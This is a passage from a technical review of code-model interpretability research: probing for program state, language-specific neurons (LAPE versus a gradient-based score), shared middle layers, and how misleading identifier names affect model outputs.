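These results have an alternative explanation that Jin and Rinard call the syntactic record. The hidden states may contain only the input grids and a list of the operations so far, and the probe itself may learn to work out the robot's position from these. An ordinary control task can't test this, because giving each state random features would also destroy the structure of the programs.

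They therefore kept the programs and hidden states but changed what the operations mean. In the "flip" version, left and right turns swap places. In the "adversarial" version, every operation gets a new meaning. For example, "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. Suppose the robot faces north and the program is "turn right, move". Normally, the robot ends up one space to the east, facing east. In the flip version, it ends up one space to the west, facing west. In the adversarial version, it ends up one space to the north, facing west.

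The researchers reran the programs with the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new program states from the original hidden states. If the hidden states encoded only a list of operations, a probe should learn one set of meanings as easily as another.

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
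| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, so Jin and Rinard conclude that a record of syntax cannot fully explain the results. But the strength of this evidence depends on whether the new meanings are as easy to follow as the original ones. Two of the five operations change the robot's direction in the original language, compared with four in the adversarial version. The adversarial version's states are therefore probably harder to work out from a list of operations, so a lower score would be unsurprising.

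Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, deal with this problem formally. Let acc(A, B) be the accuracy when a language model learns from programs with meanings A and the probe has to predict states under meanings B. For the original meanings M, an alternative M′ is a valid baseline if

acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M)

acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M)

If the alternative meanings are at least as easy to probe as the original ones, and the probe still does better with the originals, part of its accuracy must come from what the language model learned. The flip version should be as easy to probe, because swapping left and right produces a mirror image and random grids have no preferred side. The adversarial version is probably harder, so the better evidence is the flip version's smaller differences in the table, which are 5.9 points for the linear probe and under 2 for the most powerful one.

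The output grids may account for some of these differences too. They are part of the prompt and show where the robot should finish, which helps a probe predict the original states, especially towards the end of a program. With the new meanings, the robot usually finishes somewhere else, so the grids no longer help in this way. The advantage of the original meanings over the adversarial version was indeed larger for later states. For probes with two hidden layers, it grew from 2.3 points for the state two operations earlier to 11.6 for the state two operations ahead. A model that plans its program in advance could produce the same pattern, so the data fit either explanation.

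Jin and Rinard also considered whether the model had memorised states from its training data. The training programs all had at least six operations, so the model could not have memorised the results of shorter ones, and they conclude that it infers the states. However, they changed only what the probe had to predict and did not edit the model's hidden states. They mention a study in which Li and colleagues edited the internal record of the board in a model trained on the board game Othello, and the model's next moves fitted the edited board. A similar edit to the Karel model's internal record of the robot's direction would test whether the model uses this information to choose an operation.

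Researchers have run similar experiments on English, probing whether models keep track of the changing situations that a text describes. But the Karel experiment depends little on the naturalness of software, because its programs were random sequences without names, comments or human authors. The regularities that the model learned came from the link between programs and their results, so probing for behaviour can work even when code does not resemble human communication.

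### Larger models and real Python

The same is much harder to show for models trained on ordinary code, because their prompts usually contain many of the values that the program computes, and a probe may pick these up. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested four code models on Python programs from the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks. The researchers ran the programs to record the final value of a variable, then trained a probe to read that value from the models' hidden states.

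In three of the four models, the probe was 2.8 to 3.7 times as accurate as guessing from the whole vocabulary of values. But it was only 0.9 to 1.2 times as accurate as choosing at random from the values already in the prompt, which would be right about 31% of the time. The difference from this second baseline was not clear enough to rule out chance in any of the models. However, the probe matched the executed value more often than the most recent one (25% against 12%), so it may have found some trace of the computation.

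Language models' errors in predicting program state are another reason for caution. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) tested whether a Llama model could predict a program's state after each line. Without special training, the model got the complete state right only 10.6% of the time. A model that can't predict a state correctly may still represent part of it, but one wouldn't expect a probe to find an accurate trace.

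Training on execution traces greatly improves such predictions, and developers now do it on a large scale. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained partly on traces of more than 120 million functions. A successful probe of such a model would not answer Jin and Rinard's question, because the training data already contain the intermediate states.

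In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) found that a linear probe could often predict whether a model's code would be correct before the model had written any of it. Given one task that the model would solve and one that it would not, the probe ranked them correctly about 88% of the time, compared with 66% for prompt length. The model need not represent the program's behaviour for this to work, since the probe could be detecting how difficult the task is.

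Accurately reading a program's state from a model doesn't show whether the model can use that state, as *From Brewing to Resolution* notes about code reasoning in general. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* tested this with an intervention that supplied either the content the probe had read or deliberately wrong content. In all 18 runs on artificial tasks, wrong content made the models' answers worse, as expected if the content matters. With real Python, the probe's content did better than wrong content in the clearest case (0.49 against 0.33), but wrong content also repaired some answers in every model, so the improvement can't be due entirely to the value the probe found.

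## Neurons specialised for one programming language

A model that processes several languages could use the same neurons for all of them or have some that specialise in each. In models of natural language, researchers have found neurons that matter mostly for French or Chinese, and have since used the same method to look for Python and Java neurons. The method can run on code unchanged because it needs only text sorted by language, whereas syntax probes had to be redesigned.

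### Finding language neurons by entropy

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a measure called language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They fed a model text in several languages and recorded how often each feed-forward neuron was active, meaning that its value was above zero. If pₖ is the share of tokens in language k on which a neuron is active, one first rescales these shares so that they add up to 1, and then calculates their entropy:

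p′ₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₗ)

LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ · log p′ₖ

The entropy is low if a neuron is active mostly for one language, and highest if it is equally active for all of them. The table gives examples for four made-up neurons, using base-2 logarithms.

| Neuron | Active on French | Active on Spanish | Active on Chinese | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 5% | 0.73 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.58 |
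| C | 60% | 60% | 5% | 1.20 |
| D | 1.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.73 |

Neuron A is a good candidate for a French neuron, and B is not. D has the same entropy as A but is hardly ever active. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and, to exclude neurons like D, also required each to be active often in at least one language (on more than 51.5% of tokens in their largest model). They assigned each neuron to every language in which it passed this threshold, so C would count as both a French and a Spanish neuron if its entropy were low enough. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that LAPE can label shared neurons as language-specific in this way.

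Tang and colleagues tested the method on seven languages, mainly with LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. Setting a language's neurons to zero raised the model's perplexity mostly in that language. In the largest LLaMA-2 model, removing the Chinese neurons lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while removing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Raising the Indonesian neurons to their usual level for Indonesian text increased the share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%.

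Related languages were harder to separate. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered the rating for French by 1.62 points, more than the 1.50-point drop for Spanish. Chinese and Japanese shared about a quarter of their language-specific neurons. So even in natural language, a "language-specific" neuron may affect more than one language.

### LAPE on programming languages

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English. They kept the formula but selected the same number of neurons for every language, about 400 by default, to make the languages easier to compare. In Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, removing a language's neurons usually raised perplexity more for that language than for others, though the difference was smaller for Java, C#, C++ and HTML. In CodeLlama 7B, which had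 further training mostly on code, the difference was clear only for English. Kargaran and colleagues suspect that this extra training led the programming languages to share more neurons, but they have not tested this on other models.

Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, also applied LAPE to Llama 3.1 8B, but with a harder test. They asked the model to solve the HumanEval-X programming problems in five languages, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of three attempts passed all the tests. The intact model solved between 35% and 49% of the problems, depending on the language. The table shows how much these scores changed after they removed each set of neurons.

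| Neurons removed | C++ | Java | Python | Go | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | −3.6% | −5.8% | +4.6% | −2.6% | +6.1% |
| Java | −5.4% | +4.3% | +3.1% | −2.6% | +21.2% |
| Python | −17.9% | −20.3% | −7.7% | −15.4% | −36.4% |
| Go | −14.3% | −8.7% | +1.5% | −2.6% | +18.2% |
| JavaScript | −7.1% | −10.1% | −10.7% | −10.3% | +15.2% |

Removing the "Python" neurons hurt Python less than it hurt any other language, and the model became better at Java and JavaScript when each language's own neurons were removed. If LAPE had found the right neurons, the largest losses would lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right.

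Yin and colleagues attribute this result to overlap between programming languages. Many share constructs such as `for` and `while`, so a neuron that responds to loops is active in all of them, and LAPE may classify it as not specific to any language. Variable names and operators also recur across languages and can distort the entropy. This explanation is plausible and fits Kargaran and colleagues' finding that Java and C#, whose hidden states in Llama 3.1 were the most similar to those of other programming languages, were among the hardest to separate. But overlap better explains why LAPE would miss neurons than why the neurons it selected had so little effect on their own language. Natural languages also overlap, as the Spanish and French neurons show.

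The 36.4% loss for JavaScript is also less remarkable compared with a random baseline. Yin and colleagues' table for LAPE does not include one, but they later removed 2,290 random neurons from the same model, and the loss for JavaScript was 38.8%. The set of "Python" neurons was somewhat larger, at 2,752. The 36.4% loss is therefore weak evidence that LAPE selected JavaScript neurons by mistake, because removing a few thousand neurons at random may have a similar effect on this model.

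### A score based on gradients

Yin and colleagues replaced LAPE with the Programming Language Specialization (PLS) score, which combines a neuron's activation with its influence on the model's predictions. For a code sample s, let a(s) be the neuron's activation and Loss(s) the model's total surprise at the tokens of the sample. The gradient ∂Loss/∂a is the rate at which the loss changes as the activation changes. The score for language L is the average over samples in that language:

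PLS(n, L) = average of |a(s)| · |∂Loss(s)/∂a(s)|

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4. LAPE would count both as active, but their PLS scores are 0.02 and 0.2. The second neuron scores ten times as high because the prediction depends on it more.

A neuron counts as specific to a language if its score for that language is at least 1.5 times its score for any other. Yin and colleagues then rank the neurons by their highest score and keep the top 1%. The next table shows how much a model's score in each language changed when they removed that language's neurons. The random sets are the same size as the PLS sets, and Qwen is Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model with 32 billion parameters.

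| Language | Llama, LAPE | Llama, PLS | Llama, random | Qwen, PLS | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | −3.6% | −85.9% | −34.6% | −49.2% | −7.7% |
| Java | +4.3% | −44.4% | +3.7% | −47.6% | −6.4% |
| Python | −7.7% | −82.9% | −18.4% | −42.9% | −28.6% |
| Go | −2.6% | −87.7% | −5.3% | −94.0% | −18.7% |
| JavaScript | +15.2% | −43.3% | −1.5% | −18.6% | −3.7% |

Removing the PLS neurons reduced performance more than removing random ones in all ten comparisons. The effect was clearest for Go. Removing 315 neurons from Llama reduced the share of Go problems it solved from 34.8% to 4.3%, while performance on Python fell by 3.9% and performance on Java did not change.

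The random results also show how fragile the measurement is. In Llama, removing 1,008 random neurons lowered the C++ score by 24.3%, and removing 315 raised the Java score by 8.6%. A program usually fails if a single important token is wrong, so this test is probably more sensitive to small disturbances than a rating of written answers. Yin and colleagues report one figure for each random set, and repeating the random removals would show how much the results vary. Variation as large as these two changes could easily explain many of the smaller changes in the LAPE table, but not the loss of almost all Go solutions.

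### Is code the problem, or the selection method?

Yin and colleagues conclude from LAPE's failure that methods from natural language often do badly on code because of code's unique characteristics, and that a purely correlational measure such as LAPE is not enough to find the neurons that matter. The second explanation is not specific to code.

A general reason to expect PLS to win is that it nearly predicts the outcome of the test. If one sets a neuron's activation a to zero, the change in the loss is approximately

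change in loss ≈ −a · ∂Loss/∂a

PLS averages the size of this change. It therefore selects neurons whose removal should hurt the model's predictions, and Yin and colleagues then test PLS by removing those neurons. The test is still informative because it uses complete programs instead of the loss. But a measure that counts only how often a neuron is active would be at a disadvantage in any language. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, lists magnitude analysis and gradient analysis as separate approaches.

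PLS also requires a neuron to be much more important in one language than in the others, while LAPE accepts neurons that several languages share. PLS covers the attention part of each layer as well, whereas LAPE was designed only for feed-forward neurons. Tang and colleagues count about 352,000 neurons in a 7-billion-parameter model, and Yin and colleagues count about 1.5 million in an 8-billion-parameter model. Any of these differences could have contributed to the improvement.

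Yin and colleagues tested PLS only on programming languages. Finding out whether code needs its own measure would require testing PLS on natural languages too. If PLS also beat LAPE on French and Chinese, the problem would be how LAPE selects neurons.

The closest evidence suggests that this would happen. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared LAPE with their own method, which traces a model's predictions back through the network to estimate each neuron's contribution, using LLaMA-2 7B and benchmarks in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. Removing the LAPE neurons for a language hardly affected accuracy on that language's benchmark. English stayed at 45.8%, Chinese fell from 34.7% to 34.1%, and Vietnamese rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. Removing the neurons their own method selected lowered English to 34.8% and Vietnamese to 22.3%. For Chinese, however, their method did less damage than random removal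 (33.1% accuracy compared with 31.7%), so selecting neurons by their contribution isn't reliable either. Their score also differs from PLS, so this doesn't directly test Yin and colleagues' method.

LAPE has another weakness, which is not specific to code. It counts only positive activations, but unusually negative activations can also distinguish a language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that 63–72% of the English neurons it identified had a negative average activation on English text, so LAPE could not have found them.

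The choice of score can change a finding about language-specific neurons even when the languages stay the same. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) used the product of gradient and activation to locate neurons for particular natural languages in 17 models. However, an asymmetry between the languages reversed when they ranked neurons by differences in activation instead.

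Whether LAPE works also seems to depend on how researchers test it.

| Languages | Judged by perplexity | Judged by answers or programs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Works in several models (Tang and colleagues) | Works in a 70B model (Tang and colleagues), has almost no effect in a 7B model (Le and Li) |
| Programming | Works for most languages in Llama 3.1, poorly in CodeLlama (Kargaran and colleagues) | Fails in Llama 3.1 (Yin and colleagues) |

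In Llama 3.1, LAPE mostly succeeds on code by one test and fails by the other. Perplexity can rise when a model becomes less certain of its predictions, even if its first choice is still right and its programs still run. The two studies also removed different numbers of neurons, so the choice of test may not explain the whole difference. Neither study shows that LAPE fails because its input is code.

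### How specific the new neurons are

Python's PLS neurons clearly matter for JavaScript too, although Yin and colleagues say that removing a language's PLS neurons has "minimal impact" on the others. That is true of Go but not of every language. When they removed the Python neurons from Llama, the JavaScript score fell by 77.6%, almost as much as the Python score, which fell by 82.9%. The model could then solve only about 9% of JavaScript problems and 8% of Python ones. Removing a random set of neurons of the same size lowered the JavaScript score by 8.9%, so the 77.6% loss, unlike the one under LAPE, is far beyond the random baseline.

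The rule for choosing neurons allows this. A neuron with a PLS score of 3 for Python and 2 for JavaScript meets the requirement of a score 1.5 times as high, although it is important for both languages. Yet the effect runs in only one direction, since removing the JavaScript neurons from Llama made it slightly better at Python. In Qwen, removing the Python neurons lowered JavaScript performance by only 1.2%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the models' architecture or training data may explain the difference. A general claim that Python and JavaScript share neurons would be premature.

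The results for C++ and Java are more consistent. Removing the C++ neurons reduced Java performance by 35.8% in Llama and 23.8% in Qwen, while removing the Java neurons reduced C++ performance by only 9.0% and 6.2%. Yin and colleagues attribute the overlap to the syntax the two languages share. Spanish and French overlap in a similar way, although removing either language's neurons did large damage to the other.

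They also tried training only the parts of Llama that contain a language's PLS neurons. For Python, this raised the model's score on a different benchmark from 36% to 46%, compared with 42% for LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added weights. For JavaScript, LoRA did better, with 52% against 44%. On average, the model's performance in the other languages fell by 2.6% with the new method and by 7.0% with LoRA. The new method also changed fewer weights than LoRA, from about nine tenths as many for Python to less than a tenth as many for Go, which could itself explain the smaller drop. Training an equal number of randomly chosen parts would have shown whether the choice of neurons mattered.

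### Shared middle layers

If some neurons are specific to one language, others must process what languages have in common. Yin and colleagues looked for layers whose hidden states depend more on what a program does than on how it is written. They averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each function, then compared pairs of functions by the cosine similarity of their averages, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction. They paired each function with a copy whose variables had random names, and they paired solutions to the same problem in different programming languages. Both similarities were at or near their highest in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and 31 to 43 of Qwen.

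Yin and colleagues also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict which type of syntax-tree node a token belongs to. Probe accuracy was highest in the first layers, fell to a minimum around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and then rose again. They call the layers where similarity is high and probe accuracy is low "concept layers", and argue that the models represent a program's logic there independently of the programming language.

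This result may be compatible with the one for CodeBERT, where the syntax tree was easiest to recover from the middle layers, because the two probes had different tasks. The CodeBERT probe had to rebuild the nesting of the tree, while Yin and colleagues' probe labels one token at a time, which it can often do just by recognising the word. The high accuracy in the first layers may therefore mean only that the word is still easy to identify there, and the later drop need not mean that the model has discarded the program's structure.

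The similarity curves need a baseline, because the hidden states of unrelated programs may also point in similar directions. Yin and colleagues partly provide one in another experiment, where they used the similarity of hidden states to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing. This works only if matching pairs are more similar than other pairs. In Llama, layer 9 gave the best F1 score, 0.823, compared with 0.684 when they asked the model directly. In Qwen, the best layer was 38, also inside the proposed region. This is better evidence that the middle layers contain information about what a program does, but it does not show that the model uses those layers to translate between a general concept and a particular language.

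Kargaran and colleagues examined the middle layers of language models with the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from an intermediate layer into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. They gave the models code to translate between seven programming languages. From about halfway through the layers, English words and programming keywords became likely, before the correct token overtook them near the end. Among the programming languages, the one the model was translating into contributed most to these probabilities, followed by popular ones such as C++ and C#, while the one it was translating from contributed less. But many keywords, including `for` and `return`, are also English words, so the logit lens doesn't always show whether a model is using English or code as an intermediate step.

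### The semantic hub hypothesis

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed that a model represents inputs with similar meanings close together in its middle layers, even if one is Chinese text and the other English, code or an image. They call this shared space a semantic hub. Their basic test asks whether an input x is closer to a match y than to an unrelated input u of the same type as y:

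similarity(x, y) > similarity(x, u)

They also predict that the hub is partly readable in the language that dominated the training data. In Llama-3, from layer 17 until shortly before the last layer, the hidden states for Chinese text were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, the pattern reversed, and Chinese was prominent in the middle layers even for English text.

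Wu, Yu and colleagues could not run the basic test on code, because exact English equivalents of a piece of Python are hard to find, and functions and their descriptions often didn't correspond closely enough to have similar hidden states. They used a few special cases instead. After a comma in a Python list, for example, the middle layers of Llama-2 gave a higher probability to "and" than to the token that came next. Before an argument in a function call, the early and middle layers were closer to the name of the argument's role, such as "end", than to the expression the programmer had written.

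Wu, Yu and colleagues also intervened on Llama-2's hidden state. In Python, `range(5)` and `range(0, 5)` produce the same numbers, but only the second has an explicit start value. For 159 calls with one argument, they added the vector for the English word "start" to the hidden state at the opening parenthesis and subtracted the vector for "end". The model then wrote the version with two arguments in up to 67% of cases, depending on the strength of the intervention. Changing the hidden state in the direction of an English word thus changed the code in a predictable way.

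This is causal evidence of a link between English words and code, which the similarity curves of Yin and colleagues cannot provide. But the test is narrow, because words such as "start" and "end" are common in code and its documentation, and the model may have learned their connection with `range` from there. The multilingual experiment is more convincing on this point, because adding the difference between the English words "Good" and "Bad" changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as well as words from those languages did. A comparable test for code would take a vector from a Python program and use it to change what a model writes in Go.

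### What carried over from natural language

LAPE's formula runs on code unchanged, but Yin and colleagues replaced it to find neurons that affected the right language. As with natural language, some neurons matter much more for one programming language than for others, and related languages share some of these neurons. Their locations also partly match those found for natural language. In LLaMA-2, Tang and colleagues found most natural-language neurons in the first and last layers. In Llama 3.1, Kargaran and colleagues found most programming-language neurons in the first layers and a smaller group about three quarters of the way through the model. Neurons exclusive to a single programming language were mostly in the last three layers.

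In models trained mostly on English, it is hard to find English neurons whose removal leaves other natural languages intact, but Kargaran and colleagues removed English neurons with little damage to programming languages. This is evidence against the idea that these models process code by way of English, as they often seem to process Chinese. The models may still have a shared space in the middle layers, because the neurons that LAPE labels as English may handle the vocabulary of prose and not its meaning.

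Removing the PLS neurons is a causal test with a random control, which the attention studies of CodeBERT lacked. It shows that certain neurons are necessary for a model to write working Go, but not that they cause it to write in Go rather than another language. Tang and colleagues also activated neurons in their work on natural language, and this changed the language of the answer. A similar experiment with code could ask a model to solve a problem without naming a programming language, raise its Go neurons to their usual level for Go, and check whether it writes Go programs that run.

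## Renaming identifiers without changing what the program does

Researchers can learn about a model without looking inside it by changing its input program and comparing the model's outputs. Renaming identifiers suits this kind of experiment because it leaves the program's behaviour unchanged.

### Two channels in one text

*A Theory of Dual Channel Constraints* (Casalnuovo, Barr and colleagues, 2020) builds on the idea that code has two channels. The formal channel specifies what the machine executes. The natural-language channel, mainly comments and identifier names, explains the program to people and has no effect on how it runs. Programmers read both, but tracing an algorithm step by step takes effort, so a programmer who sees a function named `quicksort` will usually trust the name.

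The paper describes reading as a kind of guesswork. A writer writes code l to express a meaning m, and a reader then estimates p(m′ | l), the probability of each possible meaning m′ given the code. For a machine, one meaning has probability 1 and all others 0, but for a person, clear names and familiar constructions make the intended meaning more probable. The theory therefore suggests that programmers stick to familiar forms, as Casalnuovo's 2018 study of corpora also suggested. The paper is a short proposal without new experiments, but it cites earlier work in which language models' preferences among equivalent expressions correlated with people's.

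If the theory is right, names in ordinary code are strong evidence of what the code does, because programmers choose names and structure together to express one meaning. A model trained on such code should therefore use names. But we can't tell from ordinary test data whether it also uses structure, since both indicate the same answer. Renaming identifiers changes the names and keeps the structure, so we can test whether the model depends on the names.

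Exact equivalents are common in code, such as `i+1` and `1+i` for ordinary numbers, but almost any rewording in English changes the meaning at least slightly. Casalnuovo and colleagues note that people say "bread and butter" rather than "butter and bread" about 99% of the time, and someone who uses the rarer order may be making a joke. A model that changes its answer after an English paraphrase may therefore be right to do so.

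Renaming is an imperfect test because the new names may also be split into different tokens, and *TokDrift* found that this alone can affect a model's output.

### Swapped built-ins in 2023

*The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues, 2023) keeps familiar names but changes what they refer to. Python lets programmers reassign the names of its built-in functions. After the line `len, print = print, len`, `len` prints a value and `print` returns a length, so the correct way to print the length of `x` is `len(print(x))`.

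"The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail" took 1,000 Python functions from GitHub and added a statement before each one that swapped the names of two built-in functions. It then compared the probabilities that models gave to the original function body, which was now wrong, and to a body corrected for the swap. Every model tested, including versions of GPT-3, Codex and CodeGen, gave the wrong body a higher probability every time. In two families of text models, GPT-3 and OPT, the gap was wider for larger models.

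A model may account for the swap and still assign the corrected code a low probability because such code is very unusual, so low probability alone doesn't show that the model is wrong about the code. The researchers also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models chose correctly 10–18% of the time and GPT-4 less than 4%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the familiar names had systematically misled the models.

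These models are now more than three years old, and few programs swap `len` and `print`. Renaming ordinary variables is a milder change and produces code closer to the poorly named code that programmers encounter.

### The Face/Off experiments

*On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of renaming experiments, called Face/Off, to test whether models give names too much weight when the program's structure stays the same. The experiments compare the original names with three kinds of replacement. The table illustrates these with made-up names for the counting function from the start of this report.

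| Condition | Replacement names | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | `count_positive`, `numbers`, `count`, `n` |
| Perturbative | Similar names, chosen with CodeBERT | `tally_positive`, `values`, `total`, `x` |
| Anonymous | Numbered placeholders | `func0`, `para0`, `var0`, `var1` |
| Confusing | Names from an unrelated program | `longest_word`, `words`, `longest`, `w` |

To keep the programs' behaviour fixed, Shen and colleagues renamed only identifiers that the snippet itself defines, and changed each one everywhere it occurs. They excluded names that can affect how the program runs, such as names it looks up while running. They then checked that the syntax trees were identical apart from the names. They also changed the function's name in the 2 of 600 descriptions that mentioned it.

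They used four tasks:

- **Matching:** The model decides whether a description fits a piece of code.
- **Search:** The model ranks pieces of code for a description. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct piece, multiplied by 100.
- **Summarisation:** The model describes the code in one sentence. The score, ROUGE-L, measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference sentence.
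- **Completion:** The model finishes a function from the HumanEval benchmark, given its opening line and the start of its body but no description. The score is the percentage of functions that pass the tests.

The table shows results for some of the models.

| Task | Model | Original | Perturbative | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching (% correct) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
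| Matching (% correct) | Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| Search | CodeBERT | 93.1 | 84.2 | 72.8 | 37.1 |
| Search | GraphCodeBERT | 94.0 | 86.8 | 79.8 | 45.8 |
| Summarisation | GPT-4o-mini | 17.8 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Summarisation | CodeBERT | 19.5 | 13.2 | 13.8 | 9.8 |
| Completion (% passing) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |
| Completion (% passing) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |

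Every model scored lowest with confusing names on every task. The search score of GraphCodeBERT, which also takes data flow as input, fell somewhat less than CodeBERT's. In completion, all four models did better with placeholders than with similar names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also did better with placeholders than with the original names.

Not all of these losses are failures to understand code. The reference sentence for a summary often shares words with the original names, so a correct summary in other words gets a lower score. The problem is more basic in completion, where the rest of the function doesn't exist yet and, without a description, its name is the best statement of what it should do. If a function that did something else were renamed `longest_word`, a programmer could reasonably complete it with code that finds the longest word, but the tests would reject it. HumanEval is also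 a public benchmark, so models may have memorised some of the solutions, which could help explain how DeepSeek-Coder-V2 finished 89% of the functions correctly without a description or meaningful names.

### Whether misleading names steer the output

A lower score could mean that a model lost useful information or that the new names misled it. To tell these apart, Shen and colleagues gave the models two descriptions, one of the code and one of the unrelated program that supplied the confusing names, and asked which was right.

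| Model | Original | Anonymous | Confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

For three of the four models, placeholders made almost no difference, while misleading names caused an error in more than a fifth of cases. The misleading names must therefore have drawn the models towards the other program.

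With placeholders, GPT-4o-mini accepted only 59% of correct descriptions in the matching task, but when given two descriptions, it picked the correct one 99% of the time. It could therefore still connect the code with its description, and much of its drop in matching probably came from a greater tendency to reject descriptions.

Shen and colleagues left the names of outside functions unchanged, so some informative names remained alongside the placeholders. In a separate experiment, they also gave these functions new local names. Matching accuracy fell 2 to 4 percentage points further than in a control that added a similar but useless piece of code. The original names still appeared once, where the program linked them to the new ones, so the drop may understate how much those names helped.

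When models summarised confusingly named code, their summaries were more similar to descriptions of the other program than to random descriptions. They were still closest to the correct description, so the names influenced the summaries but did not fully determine them.

In one example, GPT-3.5-turbo had to complete a function that calculates the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of numbers from their mean. With placeholder names, the model completed it correctly. When the function was instead named `even_odd_count`, the model wrote code that counts even and odd numbers and returns the difference, although the code it received had already calculated an average. This example doesn't show how often such errors happen.

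### When the code alone determines the answer

Names can legitimately help a model summarise or complete a function, so Shen and colleagues added a control task that didn't require them. They chose 317 Python variables whose type, such as number or list, is clear from the surrounding code. They changed only each variable's name, either to a placeholder or to a name that suggests a different type, and asked the model for the type.

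GPT-3.5-turbo was correct 90.5% of the time with the original name, 88.3% with the placeholder and 89.0% with the misleading name. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 90.2%, 90.2% and 87.4%. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with misleading names (84.9%) than with the original ones (82.6%). None of the differences from the original-name results were statistically significant.

This suggests that models can ignore a misleading name when the code itself provides a clear answer. However, the control changes only one name, while the main experiments change all the names in the snippet, and recognising a list is much easier than understanding a whole function. Either difference could explain the smaller effect. Changing all the names in the type task would show how much the number of names contributes.

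Shen and colleagues also tried to reduce the models' reliance on names. They added examples of renamed code to the prompt, or told the model that names might have changed and asked it to replace them with placeholders before answering. Both methods helped in several cases, but the models still did worse with confusing names than with the original ones. They also trained smaller models further on anonymised code. This raised CodeT5's summarisation score with confusing names from 11.7 to 15.0, but lowered its score with the original names from 22.6 to 20.9. Training on an equal mixture of original and anonymised code avoided this loss, but raised the score with confusing names only to 12.3.

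The training results show that removing names is a poor general solution, because it protects a model from misleading names but also removes the accurate ones, which are far more common.

### Newer models and human programmers

Most of the models in the Face/Off study are much less capable than those of 2026. There is less evidence about newer models, and none of it covers the full set of Face/Off tasks.

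Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked small models to predict the exact output of a short Python or JavaScript function for a given input. Some of the models were from 2025 and reasoned step by step before answering. This is a stricter test than summarisation because the code and input fully determine the answer, so the names are never needed to work it out. The paper compares the models with 50 computer science students who had done the same tasks in an earlier study. The table shows the share of correct answers.

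| Model or group | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Beginners | 34.2% | 26.7% | 26.3% |
| Experts | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

The two strongest models did not need informative names, but misleading names lowered their accuracy by 11 to 12 points. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss was in JavaScript, where accuracy fell from about 58% to 38%, compared with a drop from 70% to 65% in Python. Students as a whole lost much less than the models, although beginners lost about 8 points with either kind of renaming.

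Le and colleagues conclude that experts rely less on names, and point out that no model matched the experts' improvement. But the experts were the more experienced students in a group of undergraduates. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 15 correct answers out of 27, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

The most recent model in these renaming studies is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) gave it JavaScript programs with deliberately wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that repels. In exploratory tests with readable code, the model corrected the names, apparently by working out what the calculations did.

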